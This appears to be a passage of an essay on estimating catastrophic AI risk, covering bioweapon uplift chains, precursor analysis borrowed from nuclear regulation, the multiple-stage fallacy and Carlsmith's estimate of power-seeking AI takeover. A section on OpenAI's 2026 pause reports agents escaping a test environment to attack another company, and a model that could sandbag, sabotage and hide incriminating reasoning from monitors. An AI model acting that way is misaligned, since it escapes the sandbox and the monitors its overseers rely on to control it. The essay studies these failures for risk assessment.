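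Whether people try at all could matter a great deal. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10 percent. They stay below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. No uplift trial can measure a change in the share who try, because everyone in the trial has already agreed to take part.

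The sevenfold ratio is less uncertain than either of the yearly figures, because most of the uncertainty is about factors that both columns share, such as how many people would ever want to do this. If the true number is ten times higher than Righetti thinks, both columns go up together. So although the intervals in the table overlap heavily, this doesn't mean that the capability might make no difference.

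### Forecasts that start from a condition

Another approach is to skip the steps and ask people for the total risk under a stated condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. It concerned the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave these answers:

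| Condition | Chance in the year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows suggest that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A developer can't credit all of that reduction to its own classifiers, because the experts assumed that frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and that major economies required companies to screen synthetic DNA orders. The 0.4 percent figure doesn't apply to a chain that starts with stolen weights, because the first assumption no longer holds.

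Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched them. Taken literally, the survey implies that the experts should now put the risk at 1.5 percent. A later survey suggests that people don't update so mechanically. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 experts and superforecasters after o3 had passed the test, and their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different. People who imagine AI passing a difficult test may also imagine it gaining many other abilities by then, and may find the real event less alarming.

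Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions of the laboratory trial before the results were out. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks, against 12 percent of the internet group. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent respectively. After learning the results, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

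They then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent succeed with models and 5 percent without. This fivefold uplift raised their median risk estimate to 0.7 percent, roughly double their starting estimate. In a single chain, making one step five times as likely makes the whole chain five times as likely. The estimate may have risen less because it included other routes, since the forecast covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and some attackers wouldn't need the help. If 0.2 percentage points of an original 0.3 percent came from such routes, multiplying the other 0.1 by five would give a total of 0.7 percent.

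### Entering the results in a chain

An assessor should enter an uplift result as two probabilities, one with the model and one without, for the same kind of person doing the same task. A ratio alone is easy to misuse. For example, applying the 1.42-fold uplift to a specialist who already succeeds 80 percent of the time would give a 114 percent chance of success.

The conditions of the trial determine which other steps the chain needs. If the researchers switched off the safeguards, the chain needs a separate probability that the attacker gets help the safeguards don't block. If they tested the model with its safeguards on, the result already includes their effect, and discounting for them would count them twice. If they supplied the materials, the chain needs a separate probability that the attacker obtains materials.

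The calculation should include the interval as well as the central estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of someone making a serious attempt with unblocked access in a given year is 0.2. Without the model's help, the attempt has a 0.05 chance of laboratory success, and success has a 0.1 chance of leading to mass casualties. The annual risk is then 1 in 1,000. Multiplying by 1.32, the uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated for the three core tasks together, raises it to about 1 in 760. But their interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, which gives a range of about 1 in 1,450 to 1 in 430. On the scale used earlier, the central estimate is "very low" and the upper end is "low". To get the marginal risk, the assessor subtracts the 1 in 1,000 risk without the model's help, which leaves about 1 in 3,100 at the central estimate and 1 in 740 at the upper end.

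This calculation changes only one step. The same model might also help with planning, obtaining materials or avoiding detection, and leaving those steps at their old values assumes that it doesn't. Where no study exists, the assessor can try a range of values for each step, as Righetti does, and report which step changes the total most, since that step is the best candidate for the next study.

Forecasts of total risk already include every step, so they don't belong in the chain, but they are useful for checking its final estimate. If a developer's chains imply a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic worldwide, and experts put the added risk from AI at about 1 in 100, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong, provided both cover the same thing. The experts were forecasting for the whole world and every AI model, while a developer's assessment may cover only its own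 models and the attackers it chose to include.

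## Combining the routes into a rating and revising it

A rating covers every route to a harm, so the assessor has to combine the estimates for each route. The worked example below uses invented figures. The harm is a mass-casualty attack that depends on one developer's model, and the first route is theft of the weights.

An assessor might first estimate a 0.05 chance per year that the model's weights are stolen, a 0.1 chance that a dangerous group then uses the model, and a 0.02 chance that the group succeeds. These multiply to 1 in 10,000 per year. But the last two figures are for an average group, and they rise to 0.3 and 0.05 when the assessor re-estimates them for the kind of group that can steal the weights. The assessor then adds a jailbreak route (0.0002) and an insider route (0.0005), and allows a 5 percent chance that the whole analysis is wrong and the true risk is 1 percent per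 year.

| Operation | Calculation | Risk in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First estimate | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
| Make later steps conditional on theft | 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.00075 (1 in 1,300) |
| Add the other routes | 0.00075 + 0.0002 + 0.0005 | 0.00145 (1 in 690) |
| Allow for a wrong analysis | 0.95 × 0.00145 + 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0019 (1 in 530) |

Over five years at a constant rate, the final figure comes to about 0.9 percent, against 0.05 percent for the first estimate.

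Adding the routes' probabilities approximates the OR-gate calculation, which gives 0.001449 if the routes are independent. The difference doesn't matter at probabilities this small, and the sum can't underestimate the combined probability, however the routes depend on one another.

The corrections can also lower the estimate. Suppose the developer would detect any theft quickly and alert the authorities, which cuts the chance of use by a dangerous group to 0.03 but leaves the chance of success at 0.02. The estimate for the theft route is then 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.00003, less than a third of the first estimate. The three routes together come to 0.00073, most of it from insiders, and the final figure is about 0.0012.

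### When the argument itself is wrong

The last row of the table follows Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated its probability only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

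Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported one in a billion. Nearly all of that probability comes from the case where the argument is flawed, which the report does not cover.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 percent of statistical results. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong.

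*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The physics may well be right, but nobody can be that sure the argument is sound, so the figure can't serve as the overall probability of a disaster.

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split it into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model built on it is adequate, and the chance that the calculations are correct. In an AI assessment, the theory might include the belief that a weapon maker needs weeks of help, and the model would include the list of routes. If the assessor is 98 percent sure of the theory, 97 percent sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9 percent sure of the arithmetic, the argument has about a 95 percent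 chance of being sound, as in the example. Within six months of its February 2026 report, Anthropic retroactively raised one of the report's four main ratings because the list had missed a route. One report is a tiny sample, but it gives no reason to think that a 5 percent chance of an unsound argument is too pessimistic.

The second term matters most when the estimate is tiny. The same allowance raises the first estimate of 0.0001 to about 0.0006, and five-sixths of that comes from the possibility of error. Even if better security made every known route impossible, the total would still be 0.0005.

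One objection is that an error in the analysis could equally mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. That is convincing for an estimate of one in a billion but less so for 0.00145. If the risk averaged 0.001 in cases where the analysis was wrong, allowing for error would slightly reduce the total. The 1 percent therefore needs separate justification, such as a list of the ways the analysis could fail and how bad each would be.

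Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument shrinks this term. If two independent arguments each have a 5 percent chance of a flaw, both will fail only 0.25 percent of the time, which would bring the example back down to about 0.0015. But a developer's second argument often uses the same tests and threat list as its first, so most of that gain disappears. An outside reviewer with its own evidence, as METR had for Opus 4.6, comes much closer to independence.

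### Means and medians

An assessor who is unsure of a step's probability still has to enter one number, and the natural choice is the median, the value as likely to be too high as too low. Multiplying medians generally gives too low an overall probability when the uncertainty is lopsided, as it usually is for small probabilities. If a step's probability is estimated at 0.02, the true value might be 0.08 higher, at 0.1, but it can't be more than 0.02 lower.

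A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, describes this kind of uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, the 90 percent range runs from about a fifth of the median to five times the median, and the mean is e^(1/2), or about 1.65, times the median. When three independent factors like this are multiplied, their means multiply and so do their medians, so the mean of the product is 1.65³, or about 4.5, times its median. If the 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02 of the first estimate were medians of this kind, the probability of the chain would be about 0.00045 rather than 0.0001.

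The mean is the right figure because, when a probability is uncertain, the overall chance of the event is the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the overall chance of the catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 920.

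The true risk is probably lower than the mean, as it is about 81 percent of the time in the three-factor case. That is a good reason to spend money on finding out which case holds, but until that is known, the estimate should give the remaining 19 percent its full weight.

The factor of 4.5 assumes wide uncertainty at every step, so it doesn't apply to every chain. For example, a step with a median of 0.3 can't have a range that runs to five times its median, because no probability exceeds 1. The factor is larger if the errors are positively correlated, as when the assessor has underestimated the same attackers at every step. The simplest approach is to ask experts for a range at each step, have a computer repeatedly draw a value from each range and multiply them, and average the products. The assessor should still add the allowance for a wrong analysis afterward, because the ranges cover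 errors in the numbers but not routes that the analysis left out.

### From numbers to words

On the scale used earlier, "very low" means below 1 in 500 a year, and "low" runs from there to 1 in 100. The example's first and final estimates are both "very low", although the final one is nearly nineteen times as high. Raising the chance of a wrong analysis from 5 to 7 percent would then change the rating to "low". Readers who see only the ratings would therefore notice this trivial change but not the much larger one before it.

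Verbal ratings also can't be added. Three separate routes at 0.0015 a year are each "very low" but together are "low", while three at 0.0001 are still "very low" together. An assessor who has only the verbal ratings can't tell which case applies, or multiply "unlikely" by "somewhat likely".

The NRC defines each of its ratings with a number. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a problem at a nuclear plant has "very low safety significance" if it raised the chance of damage to the reactor core by less than 1 in a million. An increase of at least 1 in a million is "low to moderate", at least 1 in 100,000 is "substantial", and at least 1 in 10,000 is "high". The NRC's "high" therefore starts at the figure rated "very low" in the AI example. The two scales measure different harms, so they don't need to match, but readers can see the difference only if they know the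 numbers.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting where experts from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed how AI developers should define such categories. It recommends tying each category to figures for likelihood and severity wherever possible, partly because people have to decide how much harm they will accept in order to set a number. Where the uncertainty is too great, it recommends defining the categories by scenarios instead, with a partial version of the harm counting as a lower tier. It recommends thresholds based only on capability as a last resort.

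A developer can publish a verbal rating with its range, such as "low, meaning somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50 a year." The range shows how uncertain the estimate is and lets later events count against it. Without a range, the developer can say afterward that "low" allowed for almost anything that happened. Publishing the range also addresses the best argument for using words alone, which is that a figure like 0.0019 looks far more precise than it is and people will repeat it without its range.

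### Setting what has happened to 1

Even a good estimate goes out of date when part of a chain happens. Nuclear regulators handle this by analyzing precursors, events in which part of an accident sequence occurs but the accident doesn't. Lewis and colleagues recommended this to the NRC in 1978, and the NRC set up its accident sequence precursor program in the summer of 1979, just after Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open in that accident, as others had before. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) notes that each earlier case was a precursor to a meltdown, but that few engineers, if any, would have believed operators could misread the symptoms as they did at Three Mile Island.

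NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Plants must report certain failures and shutdowns by law. A contractor screens the reports against fixed criteria and discards about 85 percent. For the rest, an analyst adjusts the plant's existing risk model to match what happened. If the plant lost its outside power supply, the analyst sets the probability of that event to 1. Equipment that failed counts as failed, but equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing, so that good luck doesn't lower the estimate. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million. If it is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

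In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of cooling water to the steam generators, and an operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply. The crew restored it and the core was unharmed, but the NRC still put the conditional probability of core damage at 1 in 100.

Analysts can also use precursors to estimate the rate of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes how analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and used them to estimate about one case of severe core damage every 430 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about one every 6,000 reactor-years, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, added protection and weaker links between failures. Sattison warns against reading a trend into the later reports, because the methods kept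 changing.

In the AI example, a theft raises the estimate for the first route from 0.00075 to 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. Adding the other routes brings the total to about 0.016, which is "moderate" even before any allowance for error. The rating should change even if the theft has led to no harm so far.

The assessor should set the probability of the event that actually occurred to 1, and define that event by everything known about it. If the developer knows about a theft, for example, the event is a detected theft. If detection cuts the probabilities of the later steps to 0.03 and 0.02, the route's probability is 0.0006, 25 times lower than 0.015. The new calculation therefore depends most on the evidence that the copy is under control.

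A theft also changes the estimate for future thefts. Suppose the 0.05 rests on about as much evidence as one theft in 20 years of operation would provide. Another year with a theft would make that two in 21 years, or about 0.095 a year, while a year without one would make it one in 21, or about 0.048. A single bad event should therefore move a rating much more than a year without one does.

Some precursors are periods when a safeguard was missing but nobody took advantage. For these, the NRC calculates how much the missing equipment raised the chance of core damage during that period. Suppose the insider route has a probability of 0.0005 a year with the classifiers running and 0.004 without them. An eleven-month gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms would then have added 0.0035 × 11/12, or about 0.0032, to the risk. People were exposed to this added risk during the gap even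 if a later search finds no misuse.

AI developers could use the method today, since it requires only a chain with a number for each step. Collecting complete records would be harder. Sattison describes compliance with the nuclear reporting rules as virtually absolute, because the NRC has inspectors at every plant and penalties can be severe. No AI regulator has inspectors inside a developer, so a count of known AI precursors is only a minimum.

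### When to reopen a rating

Developers already review their ratings on a schedule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Caputo and colleagues want developers to reclassify a system at fixed points from before training until after release. Neither arrangement settles how large an event has to be before the assessor should reopen a rating early. A reasonable rule would be to reopen it if any of these is true:

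- A step in a chain has happened, or a safeguard has failed, and the recalculated risk is at least twice the published figure or belongs in a higher category.
- Somebody finds a route that the assessment left out, even if it looks minor.
- A change to the model, its tools or its access makes one of the estimated steps out of date.

The doubling threshold keeps the assessor from reopening the rating for every patched jailbreak. Smaller events should go into a log, because ten of them may together justify a change. The threshold doesn't apply when the assessor finds a missing route, because the omission is evidence that the analysis was wrong. Finding one therefore raises the 5 percent as well as adding a term. In the example, both the theft and the eleven-month gap would more than double the risk.

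The recalculation shouldn't delay the response. After a serious event, NRC staff roughly estimate the risk within several days to decide how closely to inspect the plant, and the full precursor analysis comes later. An AI developer could likewise decide in advance which work stops while the assessor recalculates.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their test environment. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

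The May escape was a precursor. Suppose an assessor had put the chance of an escape at 1 in 50, and the chance that an escaped agent would attack another company at 1 in 10 (both figures are invented). The risk of such an attack would have been 1 in 500 before May, and 1 in 10 once the escape had happened. That increase would have been strong grounds to stop the evaluation until someone closed the hole.

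After the breach, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

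On August 18, OpenAI cited both developments as reasons to slow down. It had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

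OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI could act before it was sure of the Critical finding, and without first agreeing on a probability of catastrophe, because its framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But OpenAI published no risk figure before or after the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether the new safeguards cut the risk by half or by 99 percent.

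OpenAI built simulated hacking tasks designed to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

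The same overview reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The monitors use the model's reasoning as well as its actions, so a drop in flags is weaker evidence than it would have been for Sol.

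Better behavior lowers the risk, but weaker monitoring raises it. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol, but monitors caught 75 percent of its misbehavior instead of 90 percent (again, invented figures), more misbehavior would go uncaught overall. For every 1,000 times Sol misbehaved, 100 would go uncaught, while Astra would misbehave 500 times and 125 would go uncaught, an increase of 25 percent. OpenAI hasn't published the two rates needed to tell which effect is larger.

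## Whether step-by-step estimates come out too low

Some critics think that estimating a risk one step at a time tends to understate its probability, even when the assessor is careful and honest. If so, developers' ratings will tend to be too low. Defenders answer that people do even worse when they judge a long chain all at once. Psychologists have tested parts of both claims, and engineers can compare a few of their old estimates with what happened later.

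### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, for a combined chance of 1.6 percent. According to Morris (2016), Silver and his team gave Trump a 2 percent chance and compared him to earlier long shots such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. Trump won the nomination in 2016.

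The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". When Yudkowsky wrote about it, Trump had already passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 74 percent chance of the nomination. Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that usually make up the fallacy:

- **Failing to condition.** People estimate a later stage as the world looks today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has happened. Even those who know this seldom change their minds enough, because an imagined surprise moves them less than a real one.
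- **Avoiding high probabilities.** The market price implied something like 90 percent for one of the last two stages and 80 percent for the other, which would have sounded overconfident beforehand. If people give a middling probability to every stage, a longer list of stages can make any event look unlikely.
- **Ignoring other routes.** The outcome may not need every stage on the list. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

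An invented example shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he seemed. If he was, he had a 95 percent chance of passing each stage, and if not, 45 percent. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50 percent, the same as Silver's figure. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is the strong candidate, so his chances at the next five rise to 55, 62, 71, 79 and 86 percent. His chance of passing all six is 8 percent, five times Silver's figure. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the other two is 68 percent, not far from the market's estimate.

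Even in this model, Trump would probably have lost. Silver later came to a similar view, and in an excerpt in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) he calls a 2 or 5 percent chance too low and 10 or 15 percent "entirely appropriate". The six stages weren't the only problem. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver admitted the early forecasts had no statistical model behind them. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, adds that the data had pointed clearly toward Trump for a long time.

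Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was for Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 probabilities to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had considered only one route because it was far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter thought Kaufman might still have conditioned too little. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If both did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely too. Few people could work through explanations like this for 30 steps.

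Another participant in the discussion, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This is only one person's memory, but it is some evidence that the method doesn't always fail.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, points out that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is true. Byrnes thinks the critics have noticed two real mistakes: treating optional steps as required, and failing to imagine what one would have learned from the earlier steps. But many readers remember only the name of the fallacy and dismiss any argument with several stages without checking for either mistake.

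Estimates can also come out too high if someone who wants an event to look likely lists many ways it might happen and slightly overestimates each one. Ten independent routes with a 1 percent chance each give a total of about 10 percent. If the assessor gives each route 5 percent because no lower figure sounds reasonable, the total rises to about 40 percent. People seldom do this calculation explicitly. More often they say there are many ways for something to go wrong and leave the listener to conclude that it probably will.

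### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known AI example is Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021). Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone intending it. He considered systems that make plans, understand what having power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

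Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who thought the result much too low, gave quick figures for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% |
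| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

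In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Soares argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each premise somewhere near 50 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of n premises then gives an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between those figures, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the method.

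Carlsmith anticipated much of this, acknowledging in the report that people may condition too little and that adding premises tends to lower the total. The report also treats the estimate as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. But Carlsmith doesn't think people should stop splitting claims up, because squeezing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many assumptions it needs, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Carlsmith's reply to Soares gives the example of someone winning the lottery and then getting struck by lightning while a shark eats them. That really does require several unlikely events, and an estimate should count them all.

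Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak evidence against the bias, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent and acknowledged being used to thinking in six premises. A better test would give each version to a different group of people. If the group with six premises got a much lower answer, the number of premises would be the likely reason.

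As a rough check, Soares's own figures give 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six, so the extra premises lowered the result by about a tenth. Soares's estimate is more than ten times Carlsmith's in both versions. Most of that gap therefore seems to come from their different beliefs about AI, particularly how hard it is to make safe and whether people would respond in time to a disaster that fell short of catastrophe. Soares could object that the method made Carlsmith's figures moderate. We can't tell from the numbers whether it did, but Carlsmith gives specific reasons for his figures, such as the likelihood of earlier warnings and the strong incentives to prevent trillion-dollar failures.

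Carlsmith's other check was to list the ways humanity could avoid catastrophe. Soares thinks this doesn't help, because any one of those ways would be enough, so giving each a moderate probability pushes the chance of survival toward 63 in 64. Soares suggests instead listing conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of getting all three is 22.5 percent.

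Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that humanity might survive without all three. If survival is certain with all three and has a 60 percent chance when at least one is missing, the total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.6, or 69 percent, rather than 22.5 percent. The chain for survival included a step that only looked required, a flaw that critics often find in chains for catastrophe.

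An assessor can use Soares's suggestion as a check. After estimating the probability that a thief gets everything needed to cause harm, the assessor lists what the developer would need to prevent it and estimates that chain separately. If the two probabilities add up to much less than 1, one of the chains probably contains an unnecessary step or an estimate that is too low.

When several steps are likely to succeed for the same reason, Carlsmith recommends making that reason a premise. A forecaster would first estimate how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner, then estimate his chance of winning the nomination if he was and if he wasn't. Estimating the chance of theft separately for each kind of attacker works the same way.

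### What the experiments tested

Psychologists have usually found the opposite of what Yudkowsky describes: people think chains of events are more likely than they are. Maya Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), asked people to choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three such gambles:

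| To win, a player must draw | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| A red marble from a bag that is half red | 0.50 |
| A red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting it back each time | 0.48 |
| A red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red | 0.52 |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven draws, choosing the less likely gamble both times. Because the chances are so close, these choices are evidence of the direction of the error but hardly any evidence of its size.

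Tversky and Kahneman attribute both choices to anchoring, which means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. People start from the 90 percent in one gamble and the 10 percent in the other. The same thing happens with arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which is 40,320. Their median answer was 2,250, and another group that saw the same numbers in ascending order had a median of 512.

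Practice doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating the probability that several events will all happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience with the separate events. Participants' estimates of the combined probabilities then followed the true values more closely, but were still too high.

So when the product is lower than an expert's gut feeling, the gut feeling may be wrong. But the marble gambles test only how well people combine probabilities. The players knew the chance of each draw, and no draw affected another. In a risk assessment, the hard part is estimating the probability of each step, since a calculator can multiply them.

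Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to Yudkowsky's second mistake. Tversky and Kahneman had one group give high and low limits for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing, so that each limit had a 90 percent chance of being on the correct side of the true value. A second group saw the first group's median limits and estimated the odds that each was on the correct side. The first group had in effect put the odds at 9 to 1, but the second group's median estimate was 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Measured against the true values, the first group was too confident and the second too cautious. People who have to state a probability seem to stay too close to 50 percent.

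Assessors who keep their estimates near the middle will underestimate a chain of likely steps, and can overestimate a chain with one nearly impossible step. If six steps each have a probability of 90 percent, their joint probability is 53 percent, but an assessor who enters 75 percent for each gets 18 percent. If a chain has two steps of 0.9 and one of 0.001, its true probability is about 1 in 1,200, but an assessor who enters 0.75, 0.75 and 0.01 gets about 1 in 180, nearly seven times too high.

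### Missing branches

People can also underestimate the routes that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. Students who saw the full tree put about 8 percent of failures in the last branch. Another group saw the tree with three of the main branches removed. They should have put about 47 percent in the last branch, to include the failures from the missing branches, but they put only 14 percent there.

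Experienced mechanics did better, though their figure for other problems still rose only about half as much as it should have. Later research in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but didn't correct fully for the missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability. People underestimate causes that don't come to mind, and they are less likely to think of a branch that is no longer on the page.

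Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied the reverse case in *Support Theory* (1994) and found that "unpacking" an event into specific possibilities raised its judged probability. For example, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58 percent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73 percent. The effect appeared even when people couldn't take a detailed list as a hint that the items on it were common. When people were asked what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of the respondent's own phone number, the answers for the different digits added up to more than 100 percent. In later experiments, however, unpacking an event into untypical examples lowered its judged probability.

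According to *Support Theory*, listing the alternatives to an event separately makes the event look less likely. Each step in a chain is another way for the attack to fail, so a reader who sees ten separate obstacles may think the attack less likely than a reader who sees the same obstacles under one heading, even before any probabilities are multiplied.

The experiments apply to different parts of an assessment:

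| What the assessor does | Likely error in the estimated risk |
| --- | --- |
| Judges a whole chain of attack steps at a glance | Too high |
| Multiplies cautious figures for steps that are each likely | Too low |
| Judges at a glance whether any of many routes will work | Too low |
| Leaves a route off the list | Too low |
| Estimates many routes separately and adds them | Often too high |

The effect in the first row reverses when the chain describes the defense, as in Anthropic's argument that it would catch a misbehaving model in time. Someone who judges that chain at a glance will probably overestimate the chance that every step holds, and so underestimate the risk. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same tendency in planning, where people are too optimistic about projects that need every stage to go right.

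### Rockets and reactors

The Space Shuttle is a well-known case of a risk estimate that was far too low. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA for the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight. Managers put it at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers at roughly 1 in 100. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been less than 1 in a million under the managers' estimate and about 39 percent under the engineers'.

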